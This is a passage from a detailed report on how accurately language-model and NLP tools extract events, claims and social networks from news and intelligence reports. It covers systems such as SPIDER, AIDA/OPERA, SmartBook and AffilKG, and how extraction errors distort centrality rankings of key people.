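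Errors can also lean in one direction. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested models on events in Nigeria and Cameroon. One small model, Gemma, labelled up to 18% of battles between armed groups as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. This error makes combatants look like war criminals. Two models that the researchers trained on 81,104 African conflict events were right at least 94% of the time, but they still treated state forces and other armed groups differently. The texts were summaries written by human researchers, which are presumably easier to classify than raw news.

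Those summaries came from ACLED, a conflict database. *LEMONADE* (2025) describes ACLED as relying on about 200 experts, with weekly updates and three rounds of review. When ACLED's quality team rechecked 1,265 events, it found five with the wrong event type and 32 with a missing entity. GDELT is faster and covers much more, but nobody checks its records this way before they are published.

All the general-purpose models in these two tests had 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. But the GDELT Project's *Coming Soon*, which announces a fifth version of the system, lists hallucination and provenance tracking among generative AI's "severe limitations" for monitoring news. Even a model that made no extraction errors would record false events from false news stories.

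### Planted news

Someone who wants a false connection in the record can publish it repeatedly. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk in dozens of languages. Tests of its influence on automated systems have mostly involved chatbots, and their results differ on how often chatbots repeat its claims. These results do not carry over directly to event data, because a chatbot can compare sources before it answers, whereas a conventional event coder processes each article as it arrives.

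Suppose a hundred such sites carry the same invented story that Varnholt paid Eddrup. An event coder that processes them all records the payment a hundred times. The usual cleaning steps do little to correct this. The story passes a date filter because it gives today as the date of the payment. Counting distinct sources makes the story look better supported, since one owner's hundred sites outnumber the one local paper that investigated and found nothing. Removing duplicates helps, but one record of the false payment remains.

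Removing it would require a judgement about who is publishing, which intelligence agencies' sourcing standards demand and a count of websites cannot provide. GDELT's records name the website, so users can exclude known offenders if they keep a list, but keeping one is hard because there are so many sources. Klimin counted 12,459 in the three weeks of data on either side of the 2025 outage. ICEWS kept to a more stable set of sources, so an unknown website was less likely to get in, though a false story could still enter through a respectable paper that repeated it.

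If the sites later disappear, the records stay in the database, and an analyst who follows the links will find nothing left to check.

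## Tools built for analysts: SPIDER, AIDA and SmartBook

GDELT and ICEWS serve people who count events across many countries. An analyst following a single war or insurgency instead needs to get through many reports quickly and still know where each statement came from. Several US research projects have tried to help with this, but their tests provide more information about the software than about the analysts who would use it.

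### SPIDER: a graph in the browser

The Army prototype that Addepalli and colleagues described in 2020 combines existing software. The analyst uploads documents through a web browser. Stanford CoreNLP, a language-processing toolkit, finds people, organisations and locations, works out what pronouns refer to, and extracts triples. A Neo4j graph database stores the triples, and the browser draws the network. One button finds the shortest path between two nodes, and another ranks all nodes by closeness and resizes them to match. The analyst can also display only one type of tie, such as "travel".

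CoreNLP often extracts the same fact several times in different words, so SPIDER deletes triples that look redundant. If two triples share a first entity and a relation, it keeps the one with more information in the second entity. That is sensible when the choice is between "met Eddrup" and "met the customs inspector Tomas Eddrup". But if Ilse Varnholt met both Eddrup and a harbour master, the rule as the paper states it would delete the record of one meeting. On one test collection, such rules cut 8,603 triples to 4,209. Addepalli and colleagues write that the information stayed accurate, but they don't report how many of the deleted triples were true and appeared nowhere else.

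The SPIDER paper reports a test on more than 1,000 military reports written for a fictional counterinsurgency scenario in Baghdad, and gives an "approximate extraction efficiency of 75%". It does not define "extraction efficiency", so the figure could be precision, recall or something else. Part of the test material is labelled "Ali Baba Ground Truth", but the paper reports no comparison of it with the extracted graph. It also reports no trial with analysts and no check on whether the centrality button picked out the right people.

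SPIDER's labelled ties improved on bare co-occurrence. The paper counts it as an advantage that analysts would need to go back to the documents less often. But it describes no link from a tie to its source report, so an analyst who doubted a tie would apparently have had to search for the passage by hand.

### AIDA: keeping rival accounts apart

SPIDER puts everything into one graph. If one report blames soldiers for a death and another blames a gang, the graph will contain both ties, with nothing to show that they are competing accounts of the same death. DARPA (2017) announced the Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA) programme to deal with this problem. Its systems were to take in noisy, conflicting and possibly deceptive material and produce alternative explanations of what had happened.

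The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tested them in a 2018 pilot and then in three rounds, on the Russia–Ukraine conflict of 2014–15, the crisis in Venezuela and the COVID-19 pandemic. The systems built a graph for each document, merged these into one large graph, and drew hypotheses from it. NIST's *SM KBP 2018 Evaluation Plan V0.8* required the systems to merge the graphs without seeing the original documents, and to keep multiple interpretations with a confidence value for each. The restriction was meant to imitate a real agency's security rules, according to *OPERA* (Bisk and Chalupsky, 2023), the final report on a system from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Southern California.

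Every team scored low in the 2020 round, and OPERA scored especially low. A typical question was who had killed a named person at a particular protest in Venezuela, and assessors compared the answers with accounts that the evaluation team had written beforehand. When OPERA was asked in one unscored run who killed Miguel Castillo Bracho at a protest in May 2017, it returned a hypothesis that combined unrelated deaths and demonstrations and did not mention Castillo. It had found him in the data but found no event linked to him, so it used other events of the right type.

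Bisk and Chalupsky trace much of the trouble to the merged graph. When the software wrongly treated two mentions as the same event, everything attached to one became attached to the other, and further merging spread the mistake. Articles that listed many separate stories were particularly harmful. After the round, DARPA's managers agreed to let the teams use the documents' text. OPERA's developers then ignored the links between documents, built hypotheses from one document at a time, and removed duplicates by comparing their wording. This reduced 14 mostly duplicate hypotheses for the Castillo question to two. OPERA's F1 rose substantially on three questions the teams had not seen.

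In the last round, in 2022, the task changed from working out what had happened to recording who claimed what. Each "claim frame" stated the claim, who made it, whether that person considered it true or false, and details such as time and place. Systems also had to mark which claims supported or refuted one another. A bare triple doesn't record who made a claim or whether they consider it true. In a claim frame, Varnholt's denial would be recorded as the claim that she paid Eddrup, with Varnholt as the claimer and "false" as the status.

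Filling in the frames correctly was still hard. In one of OPERA's examples, the system processed the sentence "Facebook Messenger video falsely claims hot lemon juice can kill the coronavirus" and recorded the claimer as Facebook Messenger, which carried the video, rather than whoever made it.

The scoring rewarded disagreement. NIST's *TAC Streaming Multimedia KBP for AIDA Phase 3 Evaluation Plan V1.4* (2022) gave each part of a claim frame a weight: 32 each for the type of claim, its subject and its true-or-false status, 16 for the claimer, and 7.5 in total for everything else. A claim earned the weight of those parts that were correct and new compared with the claims above it in the list. Gains further down the list counted for less, and NIST divided the total by what the best possible list would have earned:

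- score = discounted gain of the system's list / discounted gain of the ideal list

Suppose the first claim in a list is that a clinic says lemon juice cures COVID-19. If the next claim is a doctor's denial, it can score the full 119.5 points before discounting, because a change of status makes all the other parts of the claim count as new. The same claim from a different clinic can score at most 23.5, and an exact repeat scores nothing. Fifty reprints of one agency story could look like fifty confirmations in GDELT, but would add almost nothing under this scoring.

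An entry counted as correct if the document supported it, so a system could record a false claim with no loss of marks. That suits a tool for setting out rival accounts, but the analyst still has to decide which account to believe.

OPERA did much better this time. Its selection and ranking software came first on six of the ten versions of the score when it used another team's extracted claims, but finished in the middle of the eight submissions when it used OPERA's own. OPERA no longer used the merged graph. These results are from 2022, and today's language models would probably extract claims far more accurately. Analysts tried some of the programme's earlier output in a separate exercise, but Bisk and Chalupsky had no formal results from it to report.

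### SmartBook: a draft with links

SmartBook drafts situation reports, the regular summaries analysts write on a developing crisis. Heng Ji, who worked on it, had earlier been among the leaders of another AIDA team, according to that team's final report, *GAIA*. AIDA also paid for part of the work on SmartBook. The tool highlights entities and events, but its main product is prose, so it is not strictly a knowledge graph. Its tests are still useful because they involved analysts and measured how reliable its links to sources were.

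For *SMARTBOOK*, Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) first interviewed ten of the US team's own contacts in military intelligence, who had one to ten years' experience of writing such reports. Nine saw AI mainly as a way to improve their work. Eight said they would trust it as they would a colleague, if it gave reliable information, showed its reasoning and stated facts they could verify. Four wanted a say in everything from the choice of sources to the shape of the narrative, while six were content to review the output as they would a junior colleague's.

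SmartBook groups news articles into major events and has GPT-4 write questions about each event, such as why an attack took place. Smaller models search the articles for sentences that answer a question and check whether those sentences are relevant. GPT-4 then summarizes the five best passages, with citations. A reader can go from a sentence in the summary to the claim behind it, then to the surrounding text and the news source.

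The same ten analysts tried the system, along with two people who had served on Canadian government boards. Eight of the ten analysts considered the information accurate and reliable. Three saw no need for further research before trusting it, while three others thought more was needed. The analysts checked sources closely at first and less as they got used to the tool. The two board members cared more about getting information quickly in the right format than about where it came from.

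The citation test was less favorable than those opinions. Although 97% of sentences had a citation, an automatic checker measured citation recall, the share of sentences that the cited passages fully supported, at 69.2%. Citation precision, which falls when a citation is irrelevant, was 64.7%. An analyst who didn't check the citations would often have trusted a sentence that its source did not fully support.

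In a separate study, one analyst with ten years' experience edited 94 summaries until they met professional standards. The analyst left 15% unchanged. Insertions came to 49.6% of the text and deletions to only 2.3%. Gangi Reddy and colleagues take the low deletion rate as a sign that the drafts are a good starting point. But a serious error can take very little editing to fix, and inaccurate information made up 18.6% of the faults the analyst identified, behind missing information at more than half.

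One of the paper's sample summaries describes a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Dnipro that killed nine people, "including a 15-year old girl, Kyrylo Tymoshenko". Tymoshenko was a man and the deputy head of the Ukrainian president's office, and he most likely announced the deaths. The paper uses the summary to illustrate useful tactical content and does not mention the mistake. A program that extracted triples from this summary could record a living official as a child killed in the strike.

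SmartBook also takes articles from Google News without assessing how credible the outlets are, although it displays a rating of each outlet's political bias. A planted story could therefore reach the draft with a working link to its source.

### Graphs and document search in 2026

Much less is public about the tools that analysts now use every day. In the opinion article *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, George (2026) reports that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, a generative AI tool that the CIA built for open-source work. The CIA's chief technology officer has warned that current models still hallucinate, or make things up. George gives no error rate for Osiris and does not say whether it draws on a knowledge graph.

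Researchers can test whether a graph would help such a tool. In *Beyond RAG for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Hamzić, Skopik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 turn short reports about hackers and malicious software into a graph. They put 3,300 questions to four kinds of system, using five language models. The first searched the documents for relevant passages, the second translated each question into a graph query, and the third did the same but also checked and repaired its queries. The fourth combined graph queries with a search of short text descriptions of the graph's contents.

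A language model graded the answers. The table shows the share the model judged unfaithful to the evidence. The bottom row shows the share of unanswerable questions that each system correctly declined to answer.

| | Document search | Graph only | Graph with repair | Graph and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 54.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Facts needing one tie | 42.0% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 2.0% |
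| Facts needing several ties | 56.7% | 18.7% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Broader analytical questions | 41.9% | 84.4% | 33.1% | 15.6% |
| Unanswerable questions | 10.0% | 46.0% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| All questions | 45.8% | 34.1% | 17.4% | 12.4% |
| Correct refusals | 0% | 44% | 0% | 76% |

Every graph-based system made far fewer errors than document search on questions of fact. On broader questions, which often concerned things the graph had no category for, using the graph alone doubled the error rate. The combined system did best overall. When the researchers asked for a software flaw's severity score, which none of the reports gave, document search answered 9.1. The graph-only system kept rewriting its query for nearly nine minutes and returned nothing. The combined system took 15 seconds to respond that it had no answer.

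The comparison put document search at a disadvantage, though. A model wrote the factual questions from the graph, so the graph was certain to contain the answers. Document search could pass on only three fragments of 200 characters each, roughly 100 words in all. Each run used 15 reports averaging 137 words, about 2,000 words altogether. Any of the leading models could read that much, but the study did not try giving them the full text.

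The grading also looks doubtful on unanswerable questions. Document search never declined to answer one, yet the grader found only 10% of its answers unfaithful. The system that repaired its queries never declined either, and the grader found 4% of its answers unfaithful. If the reports contained nothing to support an answer, both figures should be much higher.

The study supports using a graph alongside text for precise factual questions, but it does not show that a graph beats a good document search. Hamzić and colleagues confirmed that all 438 ties used permitted labels, but they did not check most of the ties for accuracy. Only 178 ties came with a supporting quotation, and only 102 identified the source report.

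## The MIT Lincoln Laboratory test: do the most important people stay the same?

Cai and colleagues tested whether the people at the top of a ranking belonged there, which none of the tests of SPIDER, AIDA or SmartBook had checked. Their 2024 paper describes a system that turns intelligence reports into a list of important people and organisations. They first measured how well software sorts names into types and finds ties. They then introduced errors at the measured rates into networks they treated as known, and counted how many of the 20 most central nodes stayed in the top 20.

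That last part was a simulation, using networks that no software had extracted from text. The paper reports no run in which the whole system read intelligence reports and produced a ranking that someone could check.

### Sorting names into types

Because the types that analysts want keep changing, Cai and colleagues assumed that an analyst could label only 100 examples of each.

Their method starts with a standard program that finds people, organisations and places. A language model suggests synonyms for the wanted type, such as "academic" and "teacher" for "scholar". For each name and each synonym, the software writes a short statement like "Joachim Sauer is a scholar" and, as it does for ties, checks whether the original sentence supports it, a technique called text entailment. The software uses the 100 examples, 50 scholars and 50 other people, to choose up to three synonyms, and a probability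 threshold for each, that give the highest F1.

The test used 23 types from a hand-labelled collection of Wikipedia sentences. The method's average F1 was 70.2%, against 59.7% for the best rival. Precision averaged 79.4% and recall 67.3%, so the method missed about a third of the names it should have labelled.

Results varied widely between types. The F1 was 88.3% for athletes but 62.4% for scholars, because the method missed half of the scholars. For a type called "show organisation", every label the method applied was correct (100% precision), but it found only 1% of the cases (recall), giving an F1 of 2%. An analyst checking that list would find no mistakes and might well conclude that the software worked. None of the 23 types was close to "trafficker" or "cartel member". Wikipedia also usually gives a person's occupation, which a report on a smuggler may not.

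### Ties, and the labels missing from the tests

To identify ties, Cai and colleagues used text entailment with a fixed threshold and no labelled examples. They tested it on ten randomly chosen relations at a time from FewRel, a collection of Wikipedia sentences. Precision was 60.9% and recall 64.4%, close to the best specialised method in the comparison. The F1 was 62.2% on FewRel but 53.9% on a second collection, WikiZSL, well behind the best method's 67.9% there. The comparison is loose because only Cai and colleagues limited themselves to ties between people and organisations.

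They also found a fault in the tests. FewRel labels only one relation per sentence, so if a sentence about a woman and her son is labelled "mother", a program that also extracts "child" loses marks for a correct relation. WikiZSL allows several labels per sentence, but they come from looking up the two names in an online database, and nobody checked them. Of 1,070 sentences labelled "father", only three were also labelled "child".

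Missing labels make precision look worse than it is, as they did for NewsExplorer. Suppose a program extracts 100 ties and 60 match the labels, so its measured precision is 60%. If 20 of the other 40 are true but unlabelled, its real precision is 80%. Measured recall could be too high or too low, because nobody knows whether the program found the unlabelled ties as often as the labelled ones.

Cai and colleagues therefore treat the published scores as a conservative estimate of how well extraction would do on a real network. That is reasonable for precision on Wikipedia sentences, but much less so for the whole system, because the simulation leaves out the step that labels people. If an analyst wants only ties between, say, soldiers and politicians, the software must label both people correctly before it can find the tie. With average recall at each step and independent errors, it would find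 0.673 × 0.673 × 0.644, or about 29%, of the true ties.

The scores are out of date because the language models behind them date from 2022 or earlier. In the 2026 tests described earlier, the best F1 scores were 49% for exact triples and 82% for types of event, but those tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and the tests left out the leading models. The simulation is still useful because anyone can run it with the precision and recall of a newer system.

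### Damaging a known network on purpose

Cai and colleagues used four real networks and four artificial ones. The real ones were social connections in the Provisional IRA (391 people and 864 ties), joint involvement in kidnappings by the Abu Sayyaf group (207 and 2,550), collaborations between network scientists (379 and 914), and contacts between participants at a 2009 computing conference (113 and 2,196). Each artificial network had 500 nodes, with about 12 ties per node.

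The simulation treats each network as the truth and damages it in two steps. First it keeps a random share of the true ties equal to the recall and deletes the rest. Then it goes through every pair of nodes that has no true tie and adds a false one with this probability:

- probability of a false tie = [(1 − precision) / precision] × true ties × recall / number of possible pairs

Multiplying the number of true ties by the recall gives the number that survive. At a precision of 60%, every 60 true ties come with 40 false ones, so multiplying the number of surviving ties by 40/60 gives the number of false ties needed. Dividing the number of false ties by the number of pairs spreads them evenly over the network.

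In the IRA network, with precision and recall both at 60%, about 518 of the 864 true ties survive, and about 346 false ones should be added. Dividing 346 by the 76,245 possible pairs (391 × 390 / 2) gives each unconnected pair a 0.45% chance of gaining a false tie, and about 342 do. The table gives the same calculation for better software.

| IRA network, precision and recall both at | 60% | 80% | 90% |
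|---|---|---|---|
| True ties kept | 518 | 691 | 778 |
| True ties lost | 346 | 173 | 86 |
| False ties added | 342 | 171 | 85 |
| Ties the analyst sees | 860 | 862 | 863 |
| Groups of three mutual contacts that survive | 22% | 51% | 73% |

The damaged network has almost exactly as many ties as the true one, so analysts can't tell from its size that two in five of its ties are false. Even at 90%, the graph wrongly connects 85 pairs of people.

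The formula has a small flaw because it divides by all possible pairs but adds false ties only to pairs without a true one. This hardly matters in the IRA network, where few pairs have ties. In the conference network, more than a third of all pairs do. At a precision setting of 60%, the formula as printed would add about 574 false ties to that network instead of 878, so the actual precision would be nearly 70%. If the team's code followed the printed formula, the test was easier for the conference network, the densest one, than for the others.

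After the damage, Cai and colleagues ranked the nodes in both versions by degree, betweenness, closeness and eigenvector centrality, and counted how many names the two top-20 lists shared. They did the same for the top five and top ten, with similar results.

### Which networks keep their top 20

The lists of the most important people changed most when ranked by betweenness or closeness. Otherwise, the outcome depended on the shape of the network. Cai and colleagues plot the overlaps on a chart but give no numbers in the text, so their results can only be described here as better or worse.

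An artificial network dominated by hubs, meaning nodes with far more ties than most, was the steadiest, and its top 20 hardly changed. Two other artificial networks, one with ties placed at random and one with ties mostly between near neighbours, kept few of their top 20. A fourth, with both hubs and distinct communities, fell in between. The real networks behaved more like the two with hubs.

Hubs stay near the top when people are ranked by degree, the number of ties each has, because they start far ahead. Suppose a hypothetical IRA member has 30 ties, and precision and recall are both 60%. On average this person keeps 18 ties and gains one or two false ones, for a total of about 20. A member with 10 true ties ends up with about 8. Chance typically shifts these totals by two or three, so the two members almost never swap ranks. In the random network, the people near the top have similar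 numbers of ties. Someone with 19 true ties ends up with about 16, and someone with 16 ends up with about 14. Chance typically shifts each total by three, so their order reverses roughly three times in ten.

Communities make it harder to identify the most important people because a central person in a divided network may be a broker, like C or D in the six-person example, whose score depends on a single tie.

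Cai and colleagues use this to explain why the conference network held up better than the network of scientists, who form clear groups. But the conference participants also averaged 39 ties each, compared with about five for the scientists. *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt, 2006) found that dense random networks withstood every kind of random error better than sparse ones, except missing ties, which did less harm in sparse networks. Density may therefore account for some of the difference, and so may the flaw in the formula. The artificial networks allow a fairer comparison because they were all the same size and had about the same number of ties. Among these, too, the networks with more community structure did worse.

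*Robustness of Network Measures to Link Errors* (Platig, Ott and Girvan, 2013) reports a limit to the good result for hubs from a similar simulation of artificial networks with 2,500 nodes. Across all nodes, scores in the hub-dominated network barely changed until about 70% of its true ties were missing. But the errors substantially changed the list of the top 10%, or 250 nodes, in both hub-dominated and random networks. This is probably because a few giant hubs keep the overall correlation high, while the nodes below them have similar scores and easily swap places. The first five names from a hub-dominated network therefore deserve more trust than those ranked 100 to 250.

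Betweenness was also fragile in a wider range of networks. *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data* (Shvydun, 2025) tested 16 measures on 113 networks, including the September 11 hijackers, the Madrid train bombers and a London gang, with 1,000 damaged copies for each kind and level of error. Betweenness and closely related measures were generally the most fragile. Degree was among the steadiest, along with PageRank, a measure devised for web pages in which each node divides its score among its neighbours. When Shvydun added false ties, on average about four and a half of the top five nodes by degree or PageRank stayed in the top five.

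These errors were milder than those in the Lincoln Laboratory test. Shvydun either added ties or removed them, but not both, and stopped at 30%. Most of the networks had fewer than 100 nodes, and 44% of them recorded which characters appear together in films, where the leading characters are in nearly every scene. That makes it easier for the top-ranked names to stay the same.

Mathematical guarantees cover only some of these measures. *Consistent Identification of Top-K Nodes in Noisy Networks* (2026) shows when the highest-degree nodes can be recovered from a network with random errors and when they provably cannot. It also analyses eigenvector centrality in hub-dominated networks. It leaves out betweenness and closeness, the two measures that did worst in the simulation, because they would need much stronger assumptions.

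### Judging a graph by its own shape

Cai and colleagues conclude that confidence in a ranking "should depend on observed network features". An analyst could trust the top names more when a few hubs dominate the graph, but should be careful when it splits into tight groups. However, the analyst sees only the extracted graph, and the errors have changed its features too.

Random errors make a network look more random. The IRA member with 30 ties now appears to have 20. A group of three people who all know one another appears in the graph only if all three ties are found, which happens 22% of the time at a recall of 60%. False ties mostly join people from different groups; in a network of ten equal groups, about nine out of ten would. A network of tight cells therefore looks much looser than it is, and the analyst misses the structure that should have been a warning.

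Hubs in an extracted graph are much more dependable evidence than an absence of groups. At these error rates, the average IRA member gains fewer than two false ties, and random errors would almost never give anyone ten. If one person has far more ties than everyone else, that person probably was a hub in the source material. This inference assumes that errors are random, but real extraction errors often aren't. For example, software that merges two people with the same name can create a hub by itself.

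Some features of a network graph come from the rule for what counts as a tie. The Abu Sayyaf network links people who took part in the same kidnapping, so each incident produces a cluster in which everyone is linked to everyone else, whether or not they ever spoke. Shvydun points out the same effect in several other terrorist and criminal networks. Linking people this way also gives very high betweenness to anyone who appears in two clusters. An analyst would need to know the rule before interpreting the shape of such a graph.

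So the advice is a sound warning, but it is hard to use as a test. Someone who knows roughly how accurate the extraction was would do better to calculate how much that error rate would change the ranking.

### Estimating how far to trust a ranking

Borgatti and colleagues, whose work received funding from the US Defense Department, suggested in 2006 that researchers could give each centrality score a confidence interval, as pollsters do with their estimates. In their random networks, the accuracy of the scores fell smoothly and predictably as errors increased. They tested only random errors in random networks, and real networks are less regular.

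Martin and Niemeyer (2017), in *Estimating the sensitivity of centrality measures w.r.t. measurement errors*, proposed a way to estimate how far the ranking in a particular observed network differs from the true one. The researcher never sees the true network, but can remove more ties from the observed one. If the researcher believes that 10% of ties are missing, a program deletes another 10% at random, ranks everyone again and records how much the order changed. It repeats this many times and uses the average change as the estimate. The method relies on the second loss of ties having about the same effect as the first.

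They reported the result as the chance that two randomly chosen nodes keep the same order, where random ordering would give 50%. The table shows that chance for a social network of 62 dolphins, which they treated as fully known.

| Chance that two dolphins keep their order | 10% of ties missing | 10% false ties added | 30% of ties missing | 30% false ties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 98.4% | 98.5% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
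| PageRank | 93.4% | 93.0% | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| Eigenvector | 93.7% | 89.3% | 85.5% | 81.5% |
| Closeness | 93.2% | 82.1% | 85.3% | 76.3% |
| Betweenness | 91.4% | 80.8% | 82.9% | 76.2% |

The figures make degree look a little better than it is, because they leave out pairs with equal scores, and many dolphins have the same number of ties. For betweenness, adding 10% false ties did more harm than losing 30% of the true ones, and the same was true in two of the three other real networks tested. One false tie can create a shortcut that changes many shortest paths at once, while a missing tie often leaves another route open.

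An analyst looking for brokers may therefore be better off with a stricter threshold that lets in fewer false ties, even if it misses more true ones. An F1 score does not show this. However, in the random networks that Platig and colleagues studied, missing ties did somewhat more harm than false ones.

Martin and Niemeyer also tried to correct for missing ties by adding random ones. This worked in random networks but rarely in real ones. For example, if everyone in a network knows only one central figure, every missing tie involves that figure, but nearly all random replacements would connect other people to each other.

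Damaging the network a second time gave better estimates. In *Influence of measurement errors on networks* (Martin and Niemeyer, 2019), the estimates were usually close when 10% of ties or nodes were wrong. At 30%, they remained good for degree and PageRank but became less dependable for the other measures. The paper recommends discarding an estimate if it varies too much from one simulated copy to the next. It does not establish what happens when the researcher assumes the wrong kind or amount of error, and it does not test a graph with both 40% of its true ties missing and 40% of its displayed ties false.

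A single reliability figure for the whole network can also hide differences between people. When Catlin and colleagues added possible missing ties to their Italian drug trafficking network, the rankings of people whom the police had not watched directly changed more. The police had recorded fewer ties among these people, so each added tie was more likely to open a new path. An analyst told that a ranking is "90% reliable" might not realise that the figure is too high for the least-watched people on it.

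For someone briefing a superior on who leads a group, the first name matters more than the order of the whole list. Frantz and Carley (2017), in *Reporting a Network's Most-Central Actor with a Confidence Level*, propose stating the probability that the person ranked first belongs there, given that some ties are missing. They estimate it from many damaged versions of similar networks, both random and hub-dominated.

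An analyst could estimate precision by checking 100 randomly chosen ties against their sources. Estimating recall takes more work, because someone has to read a sample of the documents and list the ties the software missed. Even a rough range for both would allow a simulation, and none of this needs expensive equipment. Yet Martin and Niemeyer observed in 2019 that most studies using centrality mention possible errors without estimating their effect.

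Ranking people by degree, the steadiest measure, makes sense only if the analyst wants to know who has the most contacts. A courier who connects two cells may have only two ties, and would then rank low however stable the ranking is. Degree also favors the people whom the police and press have watched most closely, and none of these random-error tests would detect that bias.

### The people who take the vacant places

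Both lists in the Lincoln Laboratory test have 20 names. If 15 names appear on both, five important people have dropped out and five others have replaced them. Cai and colleagues count this as an overlap of 15. They do not discuss who the five newcomers would be or what might happen to them.

Every newcomer counts the same, whatever their rank in the true network. Someone who was 21st and is now 19th deserved the analyst's attention nearly as much as the person who dropped out, while someone who was 300th didn't deserve it. For degree, most newcomers probably come from just below the cutoff. For betweenness, the jump can be much larger, as it was for A and E in the six-person network. The test would be more useful if it reported the newcomers' true ranks.

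The researchers could identify every newcomer to the list because they had the true network. An analyst doesn't have it, but could still check the ties of the 20 people listed. Even if each had 20 ties, the analyst would have at most 400 to look up, which is feasible before anyone opens an investigation. If the list ranked people by degree, this check would expose most of those whom false ties had put there. It would catch fewer on a list ranked by betweenness, because a person's betweenness also depends on ties between other people. In either case, it would not recover the important people whom missing ties had pushed off the list.

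The check also requires a record of which reports each tie came from. The system in the paper outputs an ordered list of names, and Cai and colleagues describe no way to trace a name back to the reports.

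## The social register test: real extraction errors against a known network

The Lincoln Laboratory team had to simulate errors because it had no large text with a known correct network. Erica Cai, the first author of its paper, later built a collection of such texts with colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and they released it in 2025 as AffilKG. Researchers could use it to run extraction software on real pages, compare the result with the true network, and test whether random errors are a fair substitute for real ones.

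### Why checked networks are scarce

Researchers have labelled plenty of text for testing extraction, but the labels rarely form a connected network. FewRel's Wikipedia sentences, for example, are unrelated, so a person named in one seldom appears in another. Other collections label short documents and yield many tiny networks. Where the labels do form a connected network, programs have often scored an F1 below 50%, so their results are little help in judging what happens when extraction goes fairly well.

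Cai and colleagues used social registers, printed directories that list the addresses, schools and clubs of a place's prominent families. Social scientists have long studied elites through these books. The network in each is simple, with two kinds of node, people and clubs, and one kind of tie, membership. For example, an entry in the Rhodesian book gives the triple (John William Melville Bellasis, member, Byo.), where "Byo." is short for Bulawayo.

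| | Pages | People | Clubs | Memberships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1892 | 299 | 5,553 | 178 | 14,061 |
| Boston, 1903 | 150 | 2,534 | 188 | 6,228 |
| Denver, 1931 | 34 | 358 | 248 | 1,352 |
| Southern US (13 states), 1951 | 826 | 6,188 | 3,107 | 13,262 |
| Rhodesia, 1963 | 169 | 898 | 767 | 2,367 |
| Miami, 1965 | 503 | 3,775 | 1,471 | 11,830 |

To establish the true club memberships, the team had a language model transcribe the scanned pages and then corrected the transcription against the images. For each book except Denver's, one researcher wrote a separate set of rules, up to 540 lines of code, to work out from layout and punctuation who belonged to which club. In the New York and Boston books, a person's clubs might be printed on the next line, beside somebody else's name, with only a bracket to show whose they were. Two other researchers labelled four to six random pages of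 each book by hand, about 200 triples per book, and the rules reproduced every club membership on those pages. Denver's book was short enough for two people to label all of it by hand.

A perfect match on 200 triples is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, but that is small compared with the errors of the software under test. The larger drawback is that the method works only on books with rigid patterns. News is much less orderly, and nobody could write 540 lines of code that find every tie in a year of newspapers.

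### Twenty-eight attempts at each register

Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, used 15 registers, counting the Denver and Rhodesian books and each of the 13 state sections of the Southern one. Two commercial text-recognition services, from Google and Amazon, and two language models, Gemini and Claude, each turned the page images into text. Seven language models from 2024 then extracted the memberships from each version of the text. They ranged from the small Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every model received the same instructions for a given book, with one worked example. Combining the four text versions with the seven models produced 28 networks per register, or 420 in all.

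Even an orderly directory can be hard to interpret. The Southern book lists each family's clubs in the same block of text as its names. The first two people named belong to all the clubs in a list unless a title such as "Mrs." comes before it, in which case only the person with that title does. A model that misses the title assigns one person's clubs to two people.

Cai and colleagues first tested four of the seven models, and F1 ranged from 54% to 96%. The smallest Llama model did worst on every book. All the models had trouble with the Rhodesian book, which is printed in two columns, and the best score on it was 86%.

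### Duplicate names and wrong members

Cai and O'Connor then took 280 false ties from each of three registers, ten for every combination of text recognition and language model, and sorted them by cause. In the table, Tennessee represents the Southern states.

| Cause of the false tie | Denver | Tennessee | Rhodesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small spelling mistake in a name | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| At least one wrong word in a name | 6% | 26% | 23% |
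| Two names fused into one | 19% | 0% | 18% |
| Wrong name from the text, already in the network | 4% | 49% | 28% |
| Wrong name from the text, not in the network | 4% | 21% | 29% |
| Invented name | 0% | 4% | 2% |

Every cause except the fourth creates a node that should not exist. Together, these causes account for 96% of the sampled false ties in Denver, 72% in Rhodesia and 51% in Tennessee. The Lincoln Laboratory simulation did not create any nodes.

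Of the 84 networks extracted from these three registers, 80 had too many nodes. Claude Sonnet's totals were never off by more than 6%. At the other extreme, Llama 3 8B extracted about 3,700 nodes from Amazon's text of the Rhodesian book, which contains 1,665 people and clubs.

An analyst would find some of these mistakes easier to notice than others. A misspelt club leaves two nearly identical names in the network, which a careful reader may notice and merge. It also usually lowers the F1 twice, because it adds a false tie and loses a true one. A tie to the wrong person or club already in the network looks normal, because both names are real and correctly spelt. Half of Tennessee's sampled false ties were like this. In a 1951 directory, such a mistake makes somebody appear to belong to the wrong club, but in a graph of a militant group it could turn a relative named in the same paragraph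 into a member.

### Extracted networks fall to pieces

To see how such errors affect the measures researchers use, Cai and O'Connor grouped the 420 networks by F1 and compared each with the truth. A component is a set of nodes that can all reach one another through ties and that, unlike a community, has no ties to the rest of the network. In the table, a plus sign means that the measure was too high on average in the extracted networks, and a minus sign means that it was too low. The last two rows give the average size of the error, regardless of direction.

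| F1 of the extracted network | 92% or more | 84–92% | 76–84% | 40–76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of components | +47% | +72% | +179% | +270% |
| Number of communities | +13% | +26% | +72% | +134% |
| Density (share of possible memberships that exist) | −5% | −9% | −17% | −35% |
| Share of nodes in the largest component | −2% | −4% | −8% | −17% |
| Average steps between nodes in the largest component | +1% | +3% | +4% | +11% |
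| Share of pairs of people with a club in common | −5% | −14% | −21% | −40% |
| Error in the size of the ten largest clubs | 4% | 12% | 19% | 28% |
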